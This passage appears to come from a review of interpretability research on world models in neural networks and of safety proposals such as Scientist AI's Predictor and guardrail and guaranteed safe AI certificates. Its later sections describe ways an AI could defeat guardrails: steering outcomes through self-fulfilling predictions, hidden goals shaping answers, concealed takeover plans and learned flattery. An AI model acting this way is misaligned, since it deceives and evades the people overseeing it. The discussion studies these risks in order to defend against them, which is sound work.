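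The researchers trained small transformers to predict the next symbol of such processes. In one process with three hidden states, each belief about the hidden state is a point in a triangle, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal on held-out data. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent everything to the center of the triangle.

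In another process, many different beliefs imply the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the exact beliefs closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-symbol probabilities much less closely (R² = 0.31). The match appeared only when the probe used all the layers together. Shai and colleagues say they did not test whether the network uses these beliefs to do Bayesian updating. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later interpreted the attention layers as building this geometry by moving information within the space of beliefs.

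Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in feedback*, added the intervention. Their data came from two simulated agents, each responding to the other's output, and the transformer represented its beliefs about the two agents in separate groups of directions. They replaced the belief about one agent with a belief from a different sequence. This closed about 98% of the gap between the transformer's original prediction and the one that Bayes' rule gives for the edited beliefs. The same kind of edit did not steer predictions effectively for some other processes.

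The separation also depended on what the network observed. In another experiment, Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's output. The beliefs about the two agents no longer separated, so the average number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variation in the activations rose from 16 to 27.

Language models seem to form belief states for processes that appear only in the prompt. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, linear probes recovered the beliefs with an R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Inserting a different belief in the last third of the layers moved the predictions toward the ones that belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not.

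High probe scores need careful interpretation here, because letters with only short-range patterns also gave surprisingly high scores for most types of process. One of the models typically predicted about as well as a formula that uses only the last three to five letters, although its activations contained enough information to do better. Someone who read the belief off the activations and applied Bayes' rule would therefore overestimate how well the model predicts.

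*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that language models represent beliefs about a distribution's mean and spread on curved surfaces, so an intervention that pushes the activations in a straight line can change more than intended.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that works much like AlphaZero. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether its policy network, run without the search, looks ahead internally. The researchers used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker one doesn't. Each puzzle has a single best line of play, so they knew which future moves to look for.

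The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. The experiment replaced these, one square at a time, with activations from a slightly altered position. Replacing those for the square where the player's *second* move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, the most influential other square reduced the log odds by only 0.55 on average. A probe predicted the second move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

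They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carries information from the second move's destination back to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead, counting both sides' moves, and considers several lines of play, but that its look-ahead behavior varies greatly with the position.

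Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which a network computes the winning line but doesn't play it. They converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. In these puzzles, the winning move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer, but the final output was a different move. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so the look-ahead still worked.

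Most of the winning moves began a sacrifice, and the network's last layers favor safe play. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The training objective doesn't explain the mistake, because the search that generates Leela's training targets put an average of 93.1% of its visits on the correct move. Even causal evidence that a network uses an algorithm therefore isn't enough to predict its output, because another part of the network can override the algorithm's result.

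### Plans in Sokoban agents

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back, so a careless move can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network that learned the game from reward alone, without an explicit world model. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a representation in the network that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network also sometimes moves the player in circles at the start of a level, which gives the network more time to compute.

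In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions form a map of the agent's plan. The researchers then built levels with a short route and a long one, and edited the activations so that the map showed the long route. When they edited the last layer, the agent walked the long route in 98.8% of levels and pushed a box along it in 80.6%. Edits based on random probes worked in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

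The delivery robot kept heading for the missing bridge because its policy didn't use the edited world model. Bush and colleagues edited the policy's plan instead, and the behavior changed. Engineers could redirect a trained policy this way without retraining it, if they can find its plan.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains part of how the network builds its plan. The network's memory has 96 channels, each with one number per square, and 59 of them store future paths. Erasing what those 59 had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. The network's weights extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time, and encode how each move changes a position. The weights therefore contain part of a world model that nobody designed.

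The agent had trained on boards 10 squares wide. Using this explanation, the researchers strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4, which enabled the agent to solve a level 40 squares wide. This is good evidence that they understood the mechanism, but they still could not label 21 of the channels.

### Recovering a world model from behavior

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that some policies must encode a world model, whatever their architecture. The theorem covers agents that receive a goal along with the current state. A goal can be a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if it achieves every such goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability. Its choices then determine an estimate of the probability *P* that a given action leads from one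 state to another, with

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof works by giving the agent either-or goals and observing its choices, without looking at its activations. For example, an agent might have to choose between crossing a bridge successfully at most *k* times in 100 attempts and crossing it successfully more than *k* times. A competent agent picks whichever is more likely. If its choice changes when *k* is around 90, a crossing succeeds about 90% of the time.

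With *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, the estimate of a probability of 0.5 is off by at most 0.075, but the estimate of a probability of 0.001 can be off by as much as 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without encoding how likely rare accidents are.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that optimize only for the immediate next state, and Richens and colleagues prove that even an optimal agent of this kind need not encode any of these probabilities. Nor does it apply to the delivery robot, whose policy has only one goal. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state of a finite, unchanging environment, though *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partial observation. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the method recovered the probabilities with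 a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals.

The theorem proves that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The Sokoban interventions provide evidence that an agent does use it, but only for one type of network in a small game.

### When the recovered model differs from the written one

Running Bayes' rule backward is a simple version of this recovery for an inference network. The faulty machine's network outputs 0.05 after an alarm, so it may have learned the outdated prior of 0.003. But it would give the same output if it had learned the correct prior and a false-alarm probability of 0.17 instead of 0.05. One output isn't enough to tell these explanations apart, which is why the theorem requires an agent that can handle many goals.

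Suppose the written world model gives a bridge crossing a 0.99 chance of success, but the policy's choices imply 0.90. If 0.99 were right and the agent were as competent as in the numerical example, the estimate from its choices would be off by at most 0.015, but the difference here is 0.09. So either the written model is wrong or the agent is less competent than assumed. We can only find out which from real crossings or other evidence about the bridge.

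If the written model is wrong, engineers can use the recovered one to correct it, but if the policy is wrong, they have to retrain it. Until they know which is wrong, the recovered model is probably the better guide to the policy's behavior. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, accurate or not, the same procedure recovers that model. The procedure won't help with an agent whose choices are inconsistent, and it may miss a disagreement between the two models about a rare accident.

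### Unknown targets and untested inputs

Most of these results depend on researchers knowing what to look for. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a language model for belief states without a known target. Eight groups of features qualified for a steering test, and all had some effect on the output. But control groups, which should have had no belief-state structure, scored about as well as most of the eight. Only one candidate had convincing support from both prediction and steering. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, which also requires a candidate set of internal states to predict transitions in new data and respond to interventions as expected.

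The tasks were also small or carefully selected. Shai and colleagues used processes with three to five hidden states. They point out that for natural language, the exact belief would have more dimensions than the network has room for. The network would have to compress it, and nobody could compute the exact belief for comparison. Jenner and colleagues chose positions where look-ahead was likely to matter, so their results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary play.

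An explanation that holds on the tested inputs can fail on others. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) notes that working out what an ideal learner would represent does not predict how a trained network generalizes to new sequences. Test inputs simulated from a written model include few observations to which the model assigns very low probability. The puzzles that Leela's last layers got wrong were probably also of a kind that never occurred in its training.

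## Safety proposals that pair a world model with a neural network

Researchers can't yet understand a large network well enough to predict what it will do in every situation. Some proposals for safe AI therefore combine an explicit world model that people can read with a network that does the inference or chooses the actions. In Scientist AI, the network learns to approximate the world model's posterior, so safety depends partly on how accurate the approximation is. Guaranteed safe AI allows the network to be opaque and unreliable, but requires a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that its behavior is safe according to the world model.

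### Theories and answers in Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents, which may pursue goals that nobody intended. It answers questions instead of acting, and it has two components. The world model generates causal theories that explain the data, written in ordinary or formal language, and samples them according to their posterior probability. A theory's prior halves with each extra bit it takes to write down. The inference machine takes a question *x* and a possible answer *y*, and returns the answer's probability averaged over the theories:

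$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_T p(y \mid x, T)\,p(T \mid x, D)$$

where *D* is the data and *T* a theory.

One intended use of these systems is as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the probability of harm is too high. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, and an action has a 0.30 chance of causing harm under one and no chance under the other. The average is 0.15, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 blocks the action. Ordinary training can produce a network that relies on only one of the theories, and if that theory predicts no harm, the guardrail allows the action.

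### Why the inference machine is a network

Bengio and colleagues use a neural network for the usual reason that exact inference takes too much computation. For example, calculating the probability that it rained given that the grass is wet requires considering snow, sleet, sprinklers and anything else the question leaves out. They prefer amortized inference to Markov chain methods, which can be slow and get stuck on one peak of the posterior.

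They also argue that describing how the world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing it well takes a large network. The equations of physics are short, but using them to predict a molecule's properties takes simulations that need a lot of computation. A short world model should need relatively little real data to learn, and it can then generate as much training data for the inference machine as the available computing power allows.

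Their main claim is that more computation should bring the network closer to the probability that the world model implies. The training objective has a single global optimum, where the network returns exactly that probability. But they acknowledge that in practice "the learned neural network will not be a global optimum".

A guarantee about the limit gives little information about the error of a particular network. Prior-data fitted networks have a similar guarantee, yet making one much larger removed only part of the disagreement between its copies. In Scientist AI, a network also approximates the posterior over theories, which adds a second source of error. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have tried these methods only on single-domain theories short enough for a network much smaller than today's leading models to generate.

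One of the two kinds of error they discuss is that the network may miss a good theory altogether, which they compare to a visually impaired person searching for mountains with only an altimeter. As with learned proposals, the answer may show no sign of the omission. They suggest giving the system every existing scientific theory to score, so that it at least doesn't overlook ideas people have already had.

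The network may also find a theory but get its details slightly wrong. One proposed remedy is to put confidence intervals around the network's output. If the estimated probability of harm is 0.06 and the interval reaches 0.12, a guardrail with a threshold of 0.10 should block the action. Such an interval doesn't help with a hazard that appears only in a theory the network never found.

A conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, so the training objective allows any answer to a question with an impossible premise, as in the Weibull experiment. Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden goal could influence these answers, so they want the guardrail to reject questions whose premises are contradictory or extremely improbable.

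### Theories that are cheap to use

The network also affects the probability the system assigns to each theory. The data usually cover only some of a theory's variables, so computing the theory's likelihood means summing over the others, and the network may have to estimate that sum. A detailed theory often gives high probability to only a few combinations of values. If the network can't find them, it underestimates the likelihood, and the theory's posterior probability ends up too low.

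For example, suppose a physical theory gives the data a log-likelihood of −100 nats and a rougher chemical theory gives −103. With equal priors, the exact posterior favors the physical theory by 20 to 1. If the network underestimates the first figure by 8 nats and the second by 1, giving −108 and −104, the system favors the chemical theory by 55 to 1. Training a variational autoencoder is similarly biased toward models that suit its encoder.

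Bengio and colleagues compare this to how science works. Quantum physics is more general than chemistry, but applying its equations to a large molecule takes too much computation, so chemists use approximations that work within a limited domain. Biologists do the same for still larger systems. A theory that nobody can compute with isn't much use for prediction, so some preference for theories that need less computation is reasonable.

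But it also means that a person can't work out the system's probabilities from the theories, the prior and the data alone. A larger network could reverse the ranking without any new evidence. The network's errors can also change the guardrail's decision. In the example with two theories, suppose the one that predicts harm requires a lot of computation, and the network's errors reduce its probability from 0.5 to 0.1. The estimated probability of harm falls from 0.15 to 0.03, and the guardrail allows the action.

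Bengio and colleagues expect the same pressure to exclude theories that contain a hidden agent with goals of its own. Ten extra bits of instructions for such an agent would divide the theory's prior by 1,024, and planning a takeover would use computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. However, the penalty also applies to true theories. If another AI has a hidden plan, a theory that describes the plan is probably longer and takes more computation to use, so it needs stronger evidence.

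The researchers who proposed Scientist AI expect that the network's direct answer to a question "will generally remain uninterpretable", even when the leading theory is readable. Similarly, a physicist who knows the equations for flowing water still makes quick guesses about it that are hard to put into words. Users could ask Scientist AI for increasingly detailed explanations, but these would make the system transparent only if they matched what the network computes.

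### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a formal safety argument for the inference machine, now called the Predictor. The Predictor takes a context *x* and a statement *y* and returns a probability *Q*(*y* | *x*). It is trained to bring *Q*(*y* | *x*) as close as possible to *P<sub>n</sub>*(*y* | *x*), the exact posterior after *n* observations.

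The training data separate facts from what people have said. Measurements, computed results and proved statements count as facts. Nearly everything else is recorded as a claim that a particular source made at a particular time. For example, the Flat Earth Society's statement that the Earth constantly accelerates upward is evidence of what the society said, and whether the claim is true is a latent variable. Wiblin, summarizing an interview with Bengio, describes the aim as asking what is probably true instead of what a human would say next.

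A second network, the Explainer, proposes statements that might help answer a question, such as the steps of a proof. The Predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages the answers over several sampled explanations. If the question involves someone's claim, the statements the Explainer proposes must include one that the claim is true.

In the alarm example, the question is whether an alarm means a fault, and the Explainer might generate the statement "the room is hot". After an alarm, the exact probability of a hot room is 0.606. The probability of a fault is 0.051 if the room is hot and 0.313 if it is cool, so the overall probability of a fault is 0.606 × 0.051 + 0.394 × 0.313 = 0.154, as before.

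The Explainer is a learned proposal model. Exact scores correct an ordinary proposal network, but the Explainer's proposals are scored by the Predictor, which is also a network. If the Predictor gave a hot room a probability of 0.95, the average would fall to 0.064 and the machine would keep running. The explanation that the room is probably hot, and that heat causes false alarms, would still look sensible. Training penalizes inconsistent probabilities, but consistent ones can still be wrong, as in self-consistency training with a learned likelihood.

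### Training without regard to consequences

Developers train today's assistants to please their users. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, this teaches models to "care" about the effects of their outputs, which leads to flattery and unintended goals. The Predictor's training must instead be consequence-invariant, meaning that no part of it, including the choice of which saved version to keep, may reward the Predictor for what its answers cause. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers, but developers can use the observed effects only as ordinary data in a later training run.

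Bengio and colleagues illustrate the idea with a number that moves one step left or right at a time. The chance of a step to the right equals the published prediction whenever that prediction is between 1/4 and 3/4, so every prediction in this range is correct. A Predictor could use this freedom to steer the number toward 10 without ever making a wrong forecast, by publishing 3/4 whenever the number is below 10 and 1/4 whenever it is above.

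Their formal condition rules this out through symmetry. Left and right are interchangeable in this world, so any pull toward 10 must come with an equal pull toward −10. Steering toward 0 is still possible, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged. An imperfect Predictor can break the symmetry through ordinary errors, so they require only that training treat a Predictor and its mirror image alike. They acknowledge that this is hard to test from the outside, and they don't analyze how many useful symmetries a realistic world would have.

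The 2026 design also handles self-fulfilling predictions differently. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause customers to withdraw their money. The 2025 paper suggested asking what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, but that answer can be wrong once people do see it. In the 2026 version, the system looks for a probability *q* that stays correct after publication:

$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\text{publish } q)\big)$$

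For the bank, a low and a high probability might both satisfy this. Explicit rules outside the network then determine which one is used, for example the safer one. People can inspect these rules.

### The bound on dangerous Predictors

The safety theorem covers a Predictor behind a guardrail, which withholds any answer whose release would raise the predicted log odds of a specified harm *H* by too much. To define a dangerous Predictor, Bengio and colleagues compare using the guarded system with never answering at all:

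$$a_H(Q) = \mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H \mid \text{use guarded } Q) - \mathrm{logit}\,P_n(H \mid \text{never answer})$$

where logit means log odds and any negative result counts as zero. If using the system raises the probability of harm from 0.001 to 0.01, *a<sub>H</sub>* is 2.3 nats. The Predictor is dangerous if *a<sub>H</sub>* exceeds a limit that people have chosen. At every step *t* of training, the theorem states that

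$$\Pr(Q_t \text{ is dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

The two terms come from grouping all possible Predictors into narrow bands with similar training loss. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the weights are random. *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training increases the share of dangerous Predictors within any band. If one in a billion random Predictors is dangerous in the worst band, and training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common in any band, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

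The proof takes only a few lines because multiplying the initial share by the largest possible increase gives an upper limit for every band. Showing that this product is small is harder. The theorem assumes that *C*<sub>bad</sub> is finite, but a finite value can still be too large for the bound to be useful, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly compute either term in practice.

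The argument that *R*<sub>shell</sub> is small rests on the claim that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. For example, if the Predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, it might have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 healthy users to severely harm them all. If one Predictor in 100 makes any given error, and the errors are independent, only one in 10<sup>20,000</sup> makes all 10,000 errors.

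The theorem doesn't assume independence, and networks often make the same mistake repeatedly. A Predictor that doesn't recognize a certain kind of manipulation could misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. The share of Predictors that make all the errors could then be one in 100. KataGo, for example, lost game after game because of its problem with rings. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

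That appendix gives a sharper bound for each loss band:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{band}) \le \exp\big[K + K^{\mu} + \log N_H - d\,\Psi\big]$$

*K* measures how strongly features that affect training, such as gradients, happen to be associated with danger. *K*<sup>μ</sup> measures any bias toward danger in the random starting weights, and *N<sub>H</sub>* is the number of error patterns that could cause the harm. The last term makes the bound small. It is the product of a rate Ψ and *d*, which is roughly the number of questions on which Predictors can differ. Bengio and colleagues expect the first three terms to depend mainly on the particular harm, and they expect *d* to be astronomically large. But if Ψ is close to zero, a large *d* doesn't make the bound small.

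The argument for expecting *C*<sub>bad</sub> to be small is that training is consequence-invariant, so no training signal points toward dangerous Predictors. Training could still favor them by accident. One could test the claim by looking for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute it, but finding none wouldn't prove it. The loss bands that matter most are also hard to sample, because random weights almost never have a loss as low as a trained network's.

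The paper offers a simpler result for readers who doubt these assumptions. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the exact posterior, and the guarded system becomes as safe as one that uses the exact posterior. This result requires the posterior to be safe over a whole deployment as well as for each answer, because small increases in risk from many answers could add up, just as a surrogate's small errors do over many observations.

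### What the bound leaves out

Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to too little data or computation, which include most of the errors described so far. The inference network that outputs 0.05 for the faulty machine has no hidden goal, but its error still leaves the machine running. Under the theorem, a Predictor can count as dangerous whatever the cause of its errors, but the argument that dangerous Predictors are rare doesn't apply if one bad answer is enough to cause the harm.

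The definition of danger also uses the posterior's estimate of harm instead of the real probability. If the data don't reveal a hazard, a Predictor that ignores it counts as safe. The argument also doesn't cover misuse, malicious prompts, deliberately biased data, agents built on top of the Predictor, or interactions between several Predictors.

### Objections and replies

Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor gains nothing by making the world more predictable, because it is trained on a fixed dataset. They add that it keeps no memory between questions in which to store a plan. Training might still produce a network with an internal search process and goals of its own, but they argue that causing serious harm would still require coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare.

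Another objection is that most text outside mathematics and science records what people said, so the Predictor might never learn to treat factual statements differently from claims. The proposal's answer is that one fact often explains many people's claims, which makes it useful for prediction. But a variable labeled "X is true" may not represent whether X is true, as Wentworth's argument about labels suggests. The proposal relies on consistency across paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements to give the variable its intended meaning, which is described as an assumption to test. It does not guarantee convergence to the truth for moral claims.

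A network's answers might also not reflect what it represents internally. The Explainer is meant to reduce this problem, because its statements contribute to the answer and training penalizes inconsistency among them. Bengio and colleagues concede that beliefs the network can't express in words could remain hidden. To limit approximation errors, they recommend wide safety margins and withholding answers when uncertainty is high.

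Some people doubt that a system that only predicts can compete with agents. The proposed answer is to handle any planning or tool use in ordinary code that people can audit, and to have the Predictor check each step. The complete system may then be an agent even if the Predictor is not.

An earlier critique, *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, argues that the approach would have the same alignment failures as agents if it succeeded, and that the proposed method would fall short for practical and theoretical reasons. It also questions how an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design partly answers that question, because the Predictor models the effects of its own answers. The concern about agents is harder to dismiss, because the 2025 paper itself describes how a user could repeatedly ask Scientist AI what an agent would do next and carry out the answers.

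### Certificates for opaque policies

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out an approach with three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that a violation is impossible or an upper limit on its probability.

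Testing alone can't provide this. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without anyone having to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, but only under the same conditions. Those conditions could change if, for example, other drivers become more aggressive once they are used to such cars.

The AI can remain unreadable, because checking a solution is often much easier than finding one. Suppose a neural network controls the cooling of a hot machine. The temperature has levels from 0, where the machine shuts down safely, to 5, where it catches fire. The machine starts at level 2. According to the world model, at each level from 1 to 4, the network's chosen setting lowers the temperature by one level with probability 0.9 and raises it by one with probability 0.1.

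A certificate for this network is a function *V* that gives each level *s* a number that is never negative. It must satisfy two conditions:

$$V(5) \ge 1, \qquad \mathbb{E}[V(s_{\text{next}}) \mid s] \le V(s) \ \text{ for } s = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

Since *V* can't increase on average, the probability of ever reaching level 5 is at most the starting value of *V*. Here *V*(*s*) = 9<sup>*s*−5</sup> works. At level 3, for example, the average next value is 0.1 × 1/9 + 0.9 × 1/729 = 1/81, which equals *V*(3). The starting value is *V*(2) = 1/729, so the probability of a fire is at most 0.14%.

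The checker needs the setting the network chooses at each level, but not the reason for the choice. If the network instead chose a setting at level 3 that raised the temperature 30% of the time, the average next value would be 0.034, well above 1/81, so the checker would reject the certificate. The engineers would then have to find another certificate, change the network or use a simpler controller.

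A valid certificate gives stronger protection than importance weights or tree search, because it covers every state in the world model. However, a safe system may still fail to get a certificate.

For most real systems, nobody can list the states or write *V* by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of a British research programme, Ammann describes neural certificates, in which *V* is itself a trained network. AI does the difficult search, and a small, trusted program checks the result. Two unreadable networks can therefore support a guarantee that people have good reason to trust, if the checker and the world model are right.

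### What the world model has to provide

The world model must cover every future effect of the AI that matters to the safety specification. Where exact modeling isn't possible, it should exaggerate the danger rather than understate it. It also has to represent uncertainty, including cases where nobody can assign probabilities, and people should be able to audit it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* ranks the options by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

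| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | none, with assumptions left implicit in the training data |
| 1 | a learned black-box simulator |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited |
| 4 | models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws |
| 5 | none, because the specification must hold in every possible world |

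The learned Pong simulators in which the ball vanished would be at level 1, and Bengio's approach would generally reach level 2. Engineers already write explicit models by hand for aircraft controllers. For more complex systems, language models could write probabilistic programs, which experts would audit.

People are especially hard to model. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model of human behavior probably cannot be both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to a general AI. It suggests listing what people might do without assigning probabilities. A guarantee for a car would then have to hold for anything a nearby pedestrian could physically do. This keeps the model readable, but the car might have to drive very slowly to meet the guarantee.

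The main criticism of guaranteed safe AI is that it moves the difficulty from the network to the world model and the specification. In the cooling example, suppose the fan is dirty and the temperature actually rises 30% of the time at every level. The certificate is still valid for the written model, but the true probability of a fire is 6.5%, nearly 50 times the certified limit. Specifications have a similar problem, because terms such as "harm" and "cause" are hard to define formally.

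Ammann's thesis includes monitoring whether new observations fit the world model. This would eventually reveal the dirty fan, because the temperature would rise about six times in 20 steps instead of the expected two or so. But 20 steps take about five cooling periods, and the chance of a fire in that time is 29%. Monitoring works better when the model's errors show up before they do serious damage.

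### Safeguarded AI in 2026

The programme Ammann directs is part of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Its founders hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only with a "gatekeeper" checking its output.

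The plan has since changed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved so quickly that it made less sense to build specialized ones to use the programme's tools. Ammann reports that the programme moved £18 million from that work to the tools. She also now considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely, so the programme focuses on making society more resilient. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

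As of May 2026, the programme had allocated all its funding for tools but still had money for applications. It is due to end in late 2027. The first applications are in cybersecurity, where AI has made attacks more dangerous and formal proofs have already worked on real systems. Ammann cites an American defense project in which verified components, including the seL4 operating system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a manned helicopter.

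Software is also a relatively easy place to start because the world model can be nearly exact. The rules of a programming language define what a program does, and engineers can model the hardware in detail. The programme aims to move on to energy grids, transport and medical devices, where the world model must also describe physical processes and people. Ammann expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme develops ways for people to find mistakes in them.
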